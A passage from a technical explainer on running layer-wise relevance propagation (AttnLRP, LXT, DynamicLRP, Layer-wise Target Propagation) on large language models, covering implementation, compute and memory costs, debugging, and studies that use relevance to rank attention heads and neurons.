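def gated_mlp(x):
    z = W_gate @ x
    gate = z * constant(sigmoid(z))        # SiLU with the identity rule
    product = gate * (W_up @ x)
    half = 0.5 * product
    product = half + constant(half)        # half rule
    return W_down @ product
```

Both functions return the same numbers as the originals. In the earlier example with factors of 3 and 2, backpropagation now goes through only half of the product, so the first factor's gradient is 1 instead of 2 and its relevance is 3 instead of 6.

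Linear layers need no change, because gradient times input already equals the ε-rule with ε set to zero. Arras and colleagues point out that the gradient version also avoids dividing by a neuron's total, a division that the explicit ε-rule needs ε to keep stable.

For constant attention, the programmer detaches the attention weights. AttnLRP instead halves the gradient at the head's output and again at the queries and keys, and leaves the softmax alone. The rest of the run is short:

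```
x = embed(tokens)                      # track gradients from here
logits = model(x)
backward(logits[last_position, target])
token_relevance = sum_over_entries(x * gradient(x))
```

The same multiplication at the vector of MLP neurons gives the relevance of each neuron at each token position.

LXT (LRP eXplains Transformers), the library that accompanies AttnLRP, originally computed relevance explicitly by replacing the backward step of each operation. Arras and colleagues found that their version was 1.8 to 2 times as fast as LXT on BERT-base and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama 3.2 1B. LXT has since adopted their approach.

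### Counting the passes

Achtibat and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass for AttnLRP with checkpointing. Checkpointing saves memory but requires the second forward pass. The number of passes does not depend on prompt length or the number of components, whereas removing tokens one at a time takes one forward pass per token and activation patching takes one per component.

These amounts of computation differ widely for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a 1,000-token prompt needs about 16 trillion operations. A GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second finishes the pass in 0.16 seconds. The backward pass takes about as long if the user switches off weight gradients, which LRP does not need.

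| Method | Passes | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP with checkpointing | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0.5 seconds |
| Removing each token in turn | 1,000 forward | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| Patching each MLP neuron | 458,752 forward | 20 hours |

These are estimates from operation counts, and real runs will be slower. Patching can take roughly half as much compute on average as the table shows, because a patched run can reuse the saved activations of all the layers below the patch. The table's figures are for runs that patch one neuron at every position at once. Patching each neuron at each position separately would take 1,000 times as long, whereas LRP's single backward pass already gives a separate value for each neuron at each position.

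At twenty hours per prompt, patching every neuron is feasible for one prompt but not for a dataset of several hundred. A sensible compromise is to rank all the neurons with LRP and patch only the top few hundred, which takes about a minute at the same speed.

### Trading time for memory

Backpropagation needs the activations from the forward pass, so a straightforward run stores them all. In the 8-billion-parameter example, the two factors of the gated MLP and their product take up about 2.8 GB across all layers, at two bytes per number. The activations from normalization and attention take up additional memory.

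During the forward pass, checkpointing saves only the input to each group of layers and discards the activations inside the group. When the backward pass reaches a group, the software recomputes these activations from the saved input, uses them and discards them again. Each group therefore runs forward twice, which is why the count includes a second forward pass.

When $L$ layers are split into groups of $k$, memory holds $L/k$ saved inputs and the activations of $k$ layers at a time. If each saved input were as large as one layer's activations, the total $L/k + k$ would be smallest at $k = \sqrt{L}$. For a 64-layer model, memory would then hold 8 saved inputs and the activations of 8 layers, instead of the activations of all 64.

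Achtibat and colleagues write that memory grows logarithmically with the number of layers, but in their table it grows with the square root. The square root fits their count of two forward passes and matches LXT's documentation. Logarithmic growth is possible if the software also divides each group into smaller groups, but it then has to repeat more of the forward computation.

There is often enough memory to save the input to every layer. In the example, those inputs take up about 0.26 GB, because the residual stream has only 4,096 entries per token.

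According to LXT's *Quickstart*, the Hugging Face library, which supplies the model code, allowed checkpointing only in training mode at the time of writing. Training mode normally switches on dropout, which sets random activations to zero, so LXT's patch sets the dropout rate to zero. The user also has to switch off gradients for the weights. For an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per number, those gradients would take up another 16 GB.

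Someone ranking neurons can save memory by multiplying each neuron's activation by its gradient as soon as the backward pass reaches its layer, then summing the products over positions. Storing one number per neuron takes less than 2 MB for the whole example model, while storing a value for every position would take almost 1 GB.

### What Achtibat and colleagues measured

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with token-by-token perturbation on LLaMA 2-13B and LLaMA 2-70B, using one machine with four 40 GB A100 GPUs. They explained one output at a time for contexts of 32 to 4,096 tokens and plotted running time, electricity cost and peak GPU memory.

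Perturbation ran on the 70B model at the full 4,096 tokens, but AttnLRP needed more than the machine's 160 GB of memory, even with checkpointing. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 GB, which leaves 20 GB for everything else. Perturbation needs far less memory beyond the weights because it can discard each layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them.

The electricity costs are running times multiplied by an assumed power and price. Achtibat and colleagues assumed an average of 130 watts per GPU and $0.16 per kilowatt-hour, which comes to about 8 cents an hour for all four GPUs. An A100 of this type can draw up to 400 watts, so running all four at full power could cost about three times as much. Electricity is a minor expense either way, and the number of GPUs a run occupies matters more.

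### What still causes trouble at scale

#### Attention over long prompts

An attention head computes a weight for every pair of positions, so the attention matrix grows with the square of the prompt length. At 12,374 tokens, the matrices of a single layer with 32 heads take up almost 10 GB at two bytes per weight. FlashAttention and similar fused kernels compute attention in small blocks, so they never store the whole matrix.

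Achtibat and colleagues left FlashAttention off in their benchmark because their LRP code needed the attention weights. Current code can use FlashAttention, so the benchmark's memory figures are probably too high for long prompts today. AttnLRP's softmax rule is the gradient multiplied by the input, and the kernel's backward pass already computes that gradient. LXT's guide to supported models therefore applies the half rule outside the kernel, by halving the gradient at the queries, the keys and the output. Constant attention is even simpler, because detaching the queries and keys before the kernel has the same effect as detaching the weights. A fused kernel still gives no relevance for individual attention weights.

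#### Quantized weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, a 70-billion-parameter model shrinks from 140 GB to about 35 GB. In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues listed the effect of quantization on relevance as an open problem. LXT now accepts 4-bit models, but its documentation recommends accumulating relevance in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wide range, to prevent numerical errors.

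An explanation computed on a quantized model describes that model, which may behave slightly differently from the original. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that logits could differ by about 0.5 between 8-bit and 16-bit runs. They use AttnLRP to explain why a model prefers a wrong token to a correct one, and they analyze only cases where the two logits differ by more than 1. Anyone explaining a narrow preference in a quantized model should first check that the full-precision model shares it.

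#### Mixture-of-experts routing

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its experts, but memory must hold all of them. How the method handles routing also affects the quality of the explanation. Achtibat and colleagues tested Mixtral 8x7B on questions whose answers appear in the accompanying text, and checked whether the most relevant token was inside the answer. This was true in 78% of cases when they treated the routing weights as constants, and in 96% when they propagated relevance through the routing softmax.

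Even then, the explanation covers only how much weight each selected expert received. Selection is a yes-or-no choice without a useful gradient, so an unselected expert gets zero relevance, even if selecting it would have changed the answer.

#### Models split across devices

If a model is too large for one GPU, its layers can be spread over several. LRP needs no new rules for this, because each rewritten operation sits inside one layer and gradients pass between GPUs as they do in training. Splitting a single layer across GPUs takes more care. For example, an RMSNorm must detach the scale computed from the whole vector, not just from the part on one GPU. Software built only to serve a model often has no backward pass, so LRP usually has to run in a training framework.

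#### One backward pass per output token

Each backward pass explains one score, so explaining every token of a 500-token answer separately takes 500 backward passes. They can all use the activations from a single forward pass over the prompt and answer if those activations fit in memory. With checkpointing, each backward pass has to recompute the activations that were not stored.

A single pass can explain the sum of the 500 logits, but this gives only the total relevance for the whole answer. A prompt word that raises one logit and lowers another may appear to have had no effect.

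Tan and colleagues reduce the number of passes by batching. They trace how relevance flows between the residual-stream vectors of different layers, so every vector in a layer is a target to explain. They make $B$ copies of the lower layer's vectors, start the backward pass from a different target in each copy, and propagate all the copies together. A prompt with $n$ targets then takes $n/B$ passes, rounded up, instead of $n$.

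They timed this on one A100 with Qwen3-0.6B:

| Prompt length | Time with $B = 1$ | $B = 8$ | $B = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 252 tokens | 1.26 s | 0.14 s | 0.09 s |
| 1,508 tokens | 6.23 s | 2.67 s | 3.45 s |

Batching helps most with short prompts, which leave much of the GPU idle. At 1,508 tokens, going from 8 copies to 16 made the calculation slower and doubled its memory use from about 0.65 to 1.3 GB, not counting the model's weights. With 8 copies and the same prompt length, Qwen3-8B took 13.3 seconds and 2.2 GB. Tan and colleagues also add up the relevance of each vector's entries, because tracing individual entries through long prompts would often be infeasible.

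### The largest models so far

The largest model with a published LRP run appears to be LLaMA 2-70B, but that run measured only the computing resources used and worked only for shorter contexts. Evidence about explanation quality comes from smaller models.

| Model | What the run did | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-70B | Measured AttnLRP's cost | Four 40 GB A100s; ran out of memory at longer contexts |
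| Mixtral 8x7B (about 47 billion parameters) | Ranked prompt tokens in question answering | SQuAD v2 dataset |
| LLaMA 2-13B | Measured AttnLRP's cost | Four 40 GB A100s |
| Qwen3-8B | Traced relevance between layers | One A100; timed up to 1,508 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | Explained errors in agent tasks | Prompts averaging 12,374 tokens |

Tan and colleagues studied only models of 8 billion parameters or fewer because they had limited computing resources. They used far larger models, including Kimi K2 Thinking with about a trillion parameters, to locate the errors in the smaller models' answers. This required only the larger models' written answers, whereas LRP needs a model's weights and a backward pass. Outsiders therefore can't run LRP on models that a company offers only through an interface.

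Nothing in the arithmetic of LRP limits it to models of 70 billion parameters or fewer, and a laboratory that can train a larger model can also run a backward pass through it. These runs do not show whether relevance remains accurate in much deeper models.

### LXT and DynamicLRP

LXT patches the Hugging Face code of known architectures. The user calls one function, which replaces the normalization, MLP and attention code with rewritten versions, and then loads the model as usual. The LXT documentation lists LLaMA, Qwen 2 and 3, Gemma 3, BERT, GPT-2 and a vision transformer among the supported models. Debug-XAI, the toolkit from Tan and colleagues' project, builds on LXT and adds support for Olmo 3.

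Patching depends on the exact model code, which Hugging Face updates regularly. The developers of LXT 2.1 tested it with version 4.52.4 of Hugging Face's transformers library and version 2.6.0 of PyTorch, according to LXT's package page. A later version may rename or bypass a function that the patch replaces. Mixture-of-experts models also need extra work. LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* offers modified code for Mixtral, but the developers no longer maintain the explicit version. The license notice matters for companies because it describes LRP as a patented technology that is free only for personal and scientific use.

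Lee and Millan Arias released their operation-level rules in December 2025 as a tool called DynamicLRP. It avoids patches by working on the autograd graph, PyTorch's record of the basic operations in a forward pass.

The difficulty is that PyTorch saves only what the gradient calculation needs. For an addition $c = a + b$, both gradients are 1, so PyTorch saves neither $a$ nor $b$. DynamicLRP needs both, because it divides the relevance of $c$ in proportion to their absolute sizes. It handles this with a placeholder called a promise:

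1. At the addition, DynamicLRP stores the relevance of $c$ and leaves empty slots for $a$ and $b$.
2. It continues down both branches until it reaches operations whose outputs it can recover from saved values.
3. From there, it recomputes the forward steps up to the addition and fills the slots.
4. It divides the relevance and sends each share down the steps that it had skipped.

Residual connections can cause a deadlock, in which one branch waits for a value that lies beyond a point the other branch has not reached. When this happens, DynamicLRP lets promises move ahead of the normal order until they reach their values.

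The modified-gradient method needs no promises for additions, because both inputs receive the same coefficient as the output. DynamicLRP needs them because it passes relevance itself from operation to operation, which lets it use rules that depend on the values.

Lee and Millan Arias checked 15 architectures and found rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in their graphs, or 99.92%. The set included Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3-0.6B, the speech model Whisper and Mamba, which uses no attention. This figure measures how many operations have a rule, not whether the rules give good explanations. Of the 25 operations without a rule, 24 are in Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers.

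They then tested accuracy on the same kind of question answering that Achtibat and colleagues used. The most relevant token lay inside the correct answer in 93.7% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large. AttnLRP had reached 94% on Flan-T5-XL, a larger model from the same family as Flan-T5-large, so the two tools seem similarly accurate on this task.

The overhead is mainly in memory. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's faithfulness score and processed 9.7 images per second against AttnLRP's 6.0, but it used 1.6 GB of memory instead of 0.96 GB. On VGG16, an older image classifier, it was slower than Zennit, another LRP library, at 21.8 images per second against 29.4, and used 2.3 GB instead of 1.4 GB. Lee and Millan Arias suggest that the extra memory in the transformer test comes from keeping the full graph. They prove that DynamicLRP's running time grows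 no faster than that of an ordinary backward pass, but they describe the tool as practical for models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters.

LXT is the better choice for a large language model it supports, because memory is the tighter limit. DynamicLRP suits smaller models with unusual architectures, where writing and checking a patch would take longer than the run.

### Signs of a broken run

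A faulty run still produces a plausible heatmap, so the user has to look for errors. The most informative check is to run the conservation test with constant attention and no biases, summing the relevance of the whole residual stream after every layer.

How the total changes helps identify the fault. If the final normalization still has its ordinary gradient, the total is almost zero in every layer below it, although individual values may be large. An unpatched normalization inside a block removes only that block's share. A gated MLP without the half rule counts its share twice. Rounding in bfloat16 can also cause small gaps, so it helps to run the check in 32-bit precision on a small model from the same family.

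After a library update, the most likely fault is a layer that LXT has left unpatched without warning. LXT can print a list of what it has replaced, and comparing this list with the model's layers will reveal any it missed. The logits should be the same before and after patching, because the patches change only the backward pass. A model with no patches would also pass this test, so the relevances should also differ from plain gradient times input. If they are identical, no patch took effect.

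NaNs ("not a number" values) often come from dividing zero by zero. A general version of the identity rule computes $f(z)/z$ and fails at $z = 0$, so Arras and colleagues set the output to a constant zero there. The pseudocode above avoids the division by detaching the sigmoid. Overflow can also cause NaNs, because the 16-bit format float16 cannot hold numbers above 65,504. Switching to bfloat16 removes the overflow, but relevances that large usually mean a rule is unstable.

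If two runs on the same prompt give clearly different relevances, dropout is probably still on.

Some strange results come from the model rather than the code. Many language models attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is, and that token can then receive very high relevance. LXT's developers warn of this skew in Qwen 3. Tan and colleagues leave such special tokens out when scaling their heatmaps so that the other tokens remain visible.

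Most of GPT-2's logits are negative, so the relevances sum to a negative number, and the heatmap for a short prompt can have its signs reversed. LXT's documentation recommends starting the backward pass with 1 at the chosen logit and $-1/N$ at all the others, where $N$ is the size of the vocabulary. The heatmap then explains the chosen logit minus the average logit, a difference that is usually positive for the predicted token.

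## Ranking the components behind a single output

To rank components by their relevances from a backward pass, the user has to decide which output to explain, what counts as one component and how to add up its relevance entries. Each decision can change which component comes first. These decisions matter more here than in relevance patching, because a single prompt provides no second run to subtract.

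### Choosing the output to explain

Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" and only four attention heads write to the logits. Head A raises the logits for city names in general, B raises the logit for "Rome", C lowers the one for "Paris", and D raises the one for "the", which could begin "the center of Rome".

| Head | "Rome" | "Paris" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
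| C | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Logit | 5 | 1 | 4 |

If these were the only three tokens, the softmax would give them 72%, 1% and 27%. The heads' relevances depend on the target:

| Target | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Rome" | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Rome" minus "Paris" | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "Rome" minus "the" | 3 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Probability of "Rome" | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.77 |

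Methods like LRP usually start from the logit of the predicted token because, as Arras and colleagues note, it relates directly to the prediction. But this ranks A first, although A does nothing to favor Rome over Paris. Starting from the difference between two tokens' logits removes the contributions common to both and reveals C, which helps only by suppressing a rival. This requires the user to name a rival, however, and D appears only when the rival is "the".

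The probability takes all rival tokens into account, weighted by how likely they are, but the softmax is almost flat when the model is confident, so every head looks almost irrelevant. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, give this as one reason to stop at the logit. They add that an error in the final softmax would spread through the whole network, because no residual connection bypasses it. They accept that a logit target misses components that help by suppressing competitors.

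When the output has an obvious rival, such as the correct answer to a question the model got wrong, the logit difference between the two is usually the best target. When there is no obvious rival, subtracting the average logit from the chosen token's logit at least removes whatever a component adds equally to every token's logit.

### Choosing a unit and adding up

A neuron has one activation per position and therefore one relevance. In Llama 3.1 8B, a head's output has 128 entries per position and a layer's output has 4,096, so the user has to sum over the entries to get a single relevance for the head or layer. Larger units tend to collect more relevance, so a combined list of heads and neurons favors heads. Ranking the two separately avoids this.

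Suppose three heads have relevances 6, −4 and 1. Ranking by signed value puts the head with −4, which suppresses the output, last, while ranking by absolute value puts it second. Use of signed values helps find components that support the output, and use of absolute values helps find all components that affect it.

Now suppose a single neuron has relevances of 6, −4 and 1 at three token positions. Their sum is 3, which hides both large values and ranks the neuron below one with relevance 4 at one position and none elsewhere. The sum is still the right score for someone who plans to switch the neuron off at every position, because the two effects would then largely cancel, but someone who plans to intervene at one position needs the separate values. The sum of absolute values, 11, shows that the neuron is active in the computation but not the direction of its effect.

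Some studies discard negative relevances before adding, which gives 7 here. This is riskier for the entries of a head, because individual entries have no fixed meaning. If a head has two entries with relevances 3 and −3, the plain sum is 0 and the positive sum is 3. Rotating the head's value vectors and undoing the rotation in its output matrix would change neither what the model computes nor the plain sum, but the positive sum could fall from 3 to 0.

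### Direct logit attribution

The first table above lists what each head writes directly to each logit. For a real model, direct logit attribution computes these numbers without a backward pass. It takes the vector $c$ that a component adds to the residual stream at the last position and compares it with $t$, the target token's row of the final matrix:

$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = \frac{\gamma \odot c}{\sigma} \cdot t .$$

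Here $\gamma$ is the learned gain of the final normalization, $\sigma$ is its scale, held constant, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

Direct logit attribution takes little compute, but it leaves out a component's effects through later layers. Suppose an early head stores "is in Rome" at the position of "Colosseum", and a later head copies that information to the last position, where it adds 6 to the logit of "Rome". Direct logit attribution gives the later head 6 and the early head 0, because a component cannot write directly to the logits of a later position. LRP passes the later head's relevance down through its values, so the early head can also receive up to 6. The two heads' scores then describe the same contribution at different stages, so comparing them is reasonable, but adding them would count the contribution twice.

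### Layer-wise Target Propagation

Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), the method of Jantsch and colleagues, extends this dot product to every layer. It starts from $t$ and computes an effective target for each point in the residual stream. The dot product of a component's output with the effective target at that point gives the component's score, including its effects through later layers. For each layer $l$, going backward, the method computes

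$$t_{\mathrm{mid}}^{(l)} = t^{(l+1)} + g_{\mathrm{MLP}}\big(t^{(l+1)}\big), \qquad t^{(l)} = t_{\mathrm{mid}}^{(l)} + g_{\mathrm{attn}}\big(t_{\mathrm{mid}}^{(l)}\big) .$$

The first term on each right-hand side is the direct route along the residual stream. The function $g$ carries the target backward through the block, with the block's activations frozen. If every $g$ were zero, only direct logit attribution would remain.

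A component can affect a block through several paths, and LTP takes a weighted sum of them:

$$g_{\mathrm{MLP}} = \mu_{\mathrm{up}}\, g_{\mathrm{up}} + \mu_{\mathrm{gate}}\, g_{\mathrm{gate}}, \qquad g_{\mathrm{attn}} = \mu_Q\, g_Q + \mu_K\, g_K + \mu_V\, g_V .$$

In the gated MLP, the "gate" path runs through the factor with the SiLU, and the "up" path runs through the other factor. The path weights sum to 1 in each block. By default, the gate and up paths get 0.5 each, the value path gets 0.5, and the query and key paths get 0.25 each.

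The effective target is the same quantity as the residual stream's propagation coefficient. LTP treats normalization, SiLU and the softmax as AttnLRP does. At the default weights, the split is also the same, because applying the half rule twice gives queries and keys a quarter each. LTP differs in letting users change the weights. Jantsch and colleagues did not compare LTP with AttnLRP, so their results are better evidence that such rankings work than that LTP improves on LRP.

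#### Results for heads and neurons

Jantsch and colleagues ranked all attention heads and MLP neurons together and tested the ranking in two ways. They kept only the top components and set the rest to zero, which should preserve the probability of the correct token, and they removed the top components, which should sharply lower it. The score is the area under the first probability curve minus the area under the second, scaled so that the intact model's probability is 100. The tasks were completing factual statements from the Known 1000 dataset and indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to finish a sentence about two people with the right name.

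| Model | Facts: LTP | Facts: best baseline | IOI: LTP | IOI: best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 188 | 70 | 127 | 76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 124 | 93 | 87 | 93 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 144 | 108 | 172 | 105 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 136 | 121 | 127 | 91 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 104 | 72 | 55 | 82 |
| GPT-2 Large | 191 | 231 | 112 | 142 |

LTP won 8 of the 12 comparisons, with its largest lead on the 32-billion-parameter model. It lost two comparisons on IOI to a simple ranking of attention heads by activation size. On GPT-2 Large, it lost to attribution patching, which uses ordinary gradients to estimate the effect of activation patching.

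The size of the scores should be read with some caution. Removing the top components brought the probability almost to zero for LTP and several baselines, so most comparisons depend on the first curve. That curve can rise above 100 because keeping only supporting components also removes the suppressing ones. On IOI with Llama 3.1, the probability passed 140% of its original value with about 0.001% of the components in place, then fell as opposing components were restored. A score of 188 therefore means that the reduced model gives the output a much higher probability than the original does, which is not quite the same as explaining the original accurately.

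A comparison with activation patching avoids this problem. Jantsch and colleagues scored all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B both ways on 200 IOI prompts. The scores correlated at 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. Among heads with a real causal effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the two scores always had the same sign. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because the order of the roughly 900 heads with almost no effect is mostly noise. The top of such a ranking is therefore much more reliable than the rest.

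#### What the path weights reveal

Changing the weights directly tests constant attention against AttnLRP. Putting all the attention weight on the value path, which amounts to constant attention, cut the component score from 88 to 29 on IOI with Llama 3.1 8B. Queries and keys therefore seem to matter a great deal for finding components, at least on a task that depends on attending to the right name.

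For the gated MLP, giving the gate path 90% of the MLP weight, rather than the half rule's even split, raised the IOI score from 88 to 153. When Jantsch and colleagues ranked input tokens of movie reviews, the even split was close to the best setting. They keep it as the default because it works reasonably well across tasks.

#### Results for input tokens

For input tokens, the test sets token vectors rather than components to zero. On Llama 3.1 8B, LTP scored 28 on factual statements, against 20 for the best baseline. On SQuAD v2, where the answer lies in an accompanying passage, it scored 75 against 72. Its lead was larger on IMDb movie reviews, 30 against 12, perhaps because the evidence for a sentiment is spread over many words. On Qwen2.5-32B, which Jantsch and colleagues tested only on factual statements, LTP scored 31 against 22. LTP did worse than other methods on factual statements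 with Qwen3-4B and on movie reviews with Llama 2.

The scores do not add up to the logit, which is expected with AttnLRP's softmax rule. On 200 factual prompts, the softmax absorbed about 2.3% of the relevance per layer, and the normalized gap at the input was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input. LTP took 129 seconds to attribute the SQuAD prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, while activation patching took 5,371 seconds.

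### Heads that read the prompt and heads that recall facts

A retrieval-augmented model receives a passage from a document collection along with the question, and can answer from the passage or from what it learned in training. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) used AttnLRP to find the attention heads behind each kind of answer in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

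Their dataset, NQ-Swap, replaces the true answer in each passage with a false one. For example, one passage credits "Knockin' on Heaven's Door" to Jacques Cousteau. If the model answers "Jacques Cousteau", it must have used the passage. If it answers "Bob Dylan" without a passage, it must have used its memory. Kahardipraja and colleagues summed each head's positive relevance over entries and positions, then subtracted the closed-book average from the open-book average:

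$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{open}}\big[R_h(y_{\mathrm{false}})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{closed}}\big[R_h(y_{\mathrm{true}})\big] .$$

They called the 100 heads with the highest scores in-context heads and the 100 with the lowest scores parametric heads. The cutoff of 100 is arbitrary, and many heads in between play both roles to some extent.

Removing heads in Llama 3.1 confirmed that the ranking finds important ones. Removing the top 20 heads of the relevant kind lowered recall (the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response) by 14% to 64%, depending on the dataset and setting, and removing all 100 lowered it by 44% to 69%. Removing random heads had little effect. The heads were identified using only NQ-Swap, but removing them also hurt performance on a second dataset, TriviaQA. An older method selects heads whose attention weights fall on the answer, and removing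 about 100 of those hurt performance as much as removing 20 in-context heads.

The two groups are not fully independent. Removing parametric heads hardly affected open-book answers, and slightly improved them when the passage was false. But removing in-context heads also hurt closed-book answers, where there is no passage. Kahardipraja and colleagues suspected that some of these heads read the question.

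To check, they computed the relevance of each attention weight and added it up by the token that the head attends to. Heads with high relevance on the question became "task heads", and heads with high relevance on the answer in the passage became "retrieval heads". Constant attention could not have produced this split, since it gives attention weights no relevance. They then used the heads to change the model's answers:

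| Heads in Llama 3.1 8B | Intervention | Recall | With random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 task heads | Copy their outputs from a prompt with a question into a biography without one | 94.8% | 18.0% |
| 50 parametric heads | Copy their outputs about one person into a question about another | 38.8% | 6.7% |
| 40 retrieval heads | Raise their attention to a poem title hidden in a biography | 93.5% | 15.9% |

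In the first test, the model answered the question that was missing from its prompt. The result for parametric heads may be weaker partly because facts are also stored in MLP layers, which the study leaves out. The study also leaves out negative relevance, although Kahardipraja and colleagues report that several heads inhibit the answer. The task heads did not transfer to translation, so the researchers had to find a new set of 15 heads for it.

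Once relevance has identified the retrieval heads, later runs don't need a backward pass. Kahardipraja and colleagues trained a linear classifier on these heads' direct contributions to the answer's logit to tell whether an answer came from the passage or from memory. Its ROC AUC, the chance that it scores a random answer from the passage above a random answer from memory, was at least 94% in all three models. Combined with attention weights, the same scores located the source token in 84% to 97% of cases, compared with 96% to 99% for a full AttnLRP pass.

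#### Relevance against patching for choosing heads

Ranking heads by relevance may select different heads than ranking them by patching, even when both selections work. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) chose 20 heads per model for carrying out short instructions such as "Find the antonym". They ranked the heads once with AttnLRP and once by patching them one at a time. They then inserted the chosen heads' average outputs into prompts that contained only the query.

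The relevance ranking was about 500 times as fast as the other method, processing 1,339 samples per minute compared with 3, averaged over three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. It also gave higher accuracy in every model, by up to 19 percentage points. The two methods chose mostly different heads, and the heads they shared were in the middle layers.

The accuracy gain is hard to credit to LRP alone. Pham and colleagues hand-marked the words that define each task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city", and counted only the relevance assigned to those words. The patching method did not use this information. The advantage also disappeared when they chose a separate set of heads for each task instead of one set for all tasks.

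### How deep a token's relevance reaches

Ranking relevance by layer can also show when the model uses a part of the prompt. The relevance at a token's own position tends to fall once later positions have copied the information they use from it. *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern to define Major Relevance Depth, the layer at which a token's AttnLRP relevance, summed from the first layer upward, reaches 95% of its total. If a token's relevance in four layers is 50, 30, 16 and 4, the running sum is 50, 80, 96 and 100, so the depth is 3.

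Gao and colleagues applied the method to reading comprehension with an English passage and questions in other languages, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The dataset, XQuAD, has the same 1,190 questions in 12 languages. The average depth was about 0.4 of the way through the model for the question and about 0.7 for the passage. They concluded that the model first encodes the question in a form that languages share, then uses it to find the answer. The pattern was more stable for questions that the model answered well in every language.

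The measure exaggerates the gap because it gives each part of the prompt the depth of its deepest token. A passage has many more tokens than a question, so its maximum would tend to be higher even if the tokens behaved alike. Other evidence supports the two phases. Gao and colleagues compared the model's internal vectors for parallel English and non-English prompts and found that the similarity between the vectors at the last token held steady from about the middle layers on. Kahardipraja and colleagues found that, in the same model, relevance on the question peaked in the middle layers and relevance on the answer peaked later. Neither result shows what disrupting a phase would do.

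### Neurons for one language

*CRANE* looks for MLP neurons that a multilingual model needs for English, Chinese or Vietnamese. It counts each column of an MLP's projection matrices as a neuron, which is broader than the usual definition. AttnLRP gives every neuron a relevance on each prompt, summed over tokens, so that a neuron has a distribution of relevances for each language. The selection then uses the kurtosis of that distribution:

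$$\mathrm{kurtosis}(R_n) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(R_n - \mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4} ,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. A high value means that most relevances lie close together and a few lie far away. The method selects neurons with high kurtosis in the target language and low kurtosis in the others.

Kurtosis is an odd measure of importance because it doesn't depend on the size of the relevance values. A neuron with relevance 1 on one prompt in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98, and the result is the same if the 1 is replaced by 0.001. A neuron that contributes strongly and evenly to every Vietnamese prompt can have a very low kurtosis. The method therefore depends on its second step, which sets the selected neurons to zero and measures the damage.

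The table shows how many percentage points LLaMA 2-7B lost on a multiple-choice test in each language:

| Neurons set to zero | English (from 45.8%) | Chinese (from 34.7%) | Vietnamese (from 37.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English set | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Chinese set | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Vietnamese set | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 |

Only the Vietnamese set is clearly selective. It lowered the Vietnamese score to 22.3%, about chance for four-option questions. But the Vietnamese set also hurt English almost as much as the English set did. The Chinese set hurt Chinese least of all. On a combined measure of damage and selectivity, the Chinese set scored 0.08, while a random set of the same size scored 0.15. *CRANE* nevertheless describes its advantage over random sets as consistent.

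The relevance-based sets did contain neurons that matter for performance. Masking sets chosen by how often neurons activate in a language barely changed any score, and masking the Vietnamese one slightly raised the Vietnamese score. Masking random sets also lowered scores much less than masking the relevance-based English and Vietnamese sets.

The same neurons kept some of their effect in the chat version of the model, which had received further training. Masking the Vietnamese set lowered the chat model's Vietnamese test score from 40.7% to 28.7%. In open-ended answers, which GPT-4o graded from 1 to 10, masking the English set lowered the Vietnamese grade (from 7.0 to 3.2) more than the English grade (from 8.0 to 5.9). Many of the "English" neurons probably contribute to all three languages, and Vietnamese may have less spare capacity.

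## Comparing two prompts to find the components that cause a difference

A ranking from a single prompt mixes components that determine the answer with components that matter for any similar prompt, such as a head that raises the logits of all city names after "The Colosseum is in". Comparing two logits removes this head from the ranking only if it raises both equally.

Comparison with a second prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", removes more of this shared work. A component that prepares the model to name a place has about the same activation on both prompts, so subtracting one activation from the other leaves almost nothing. The subtraction does leave a difference in components that carry the identity of the landmark. The causal question is then how the output would change if such a component had its activation from the other prompt. Activation patching measures this effect directly, so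 researchers can use it to check a faster estimate.

### Attribution patching and relevance patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching every component at once, using gradients. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient with LRP's propagation coefficient. In the notation of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, the two estimates for a component $n$ are

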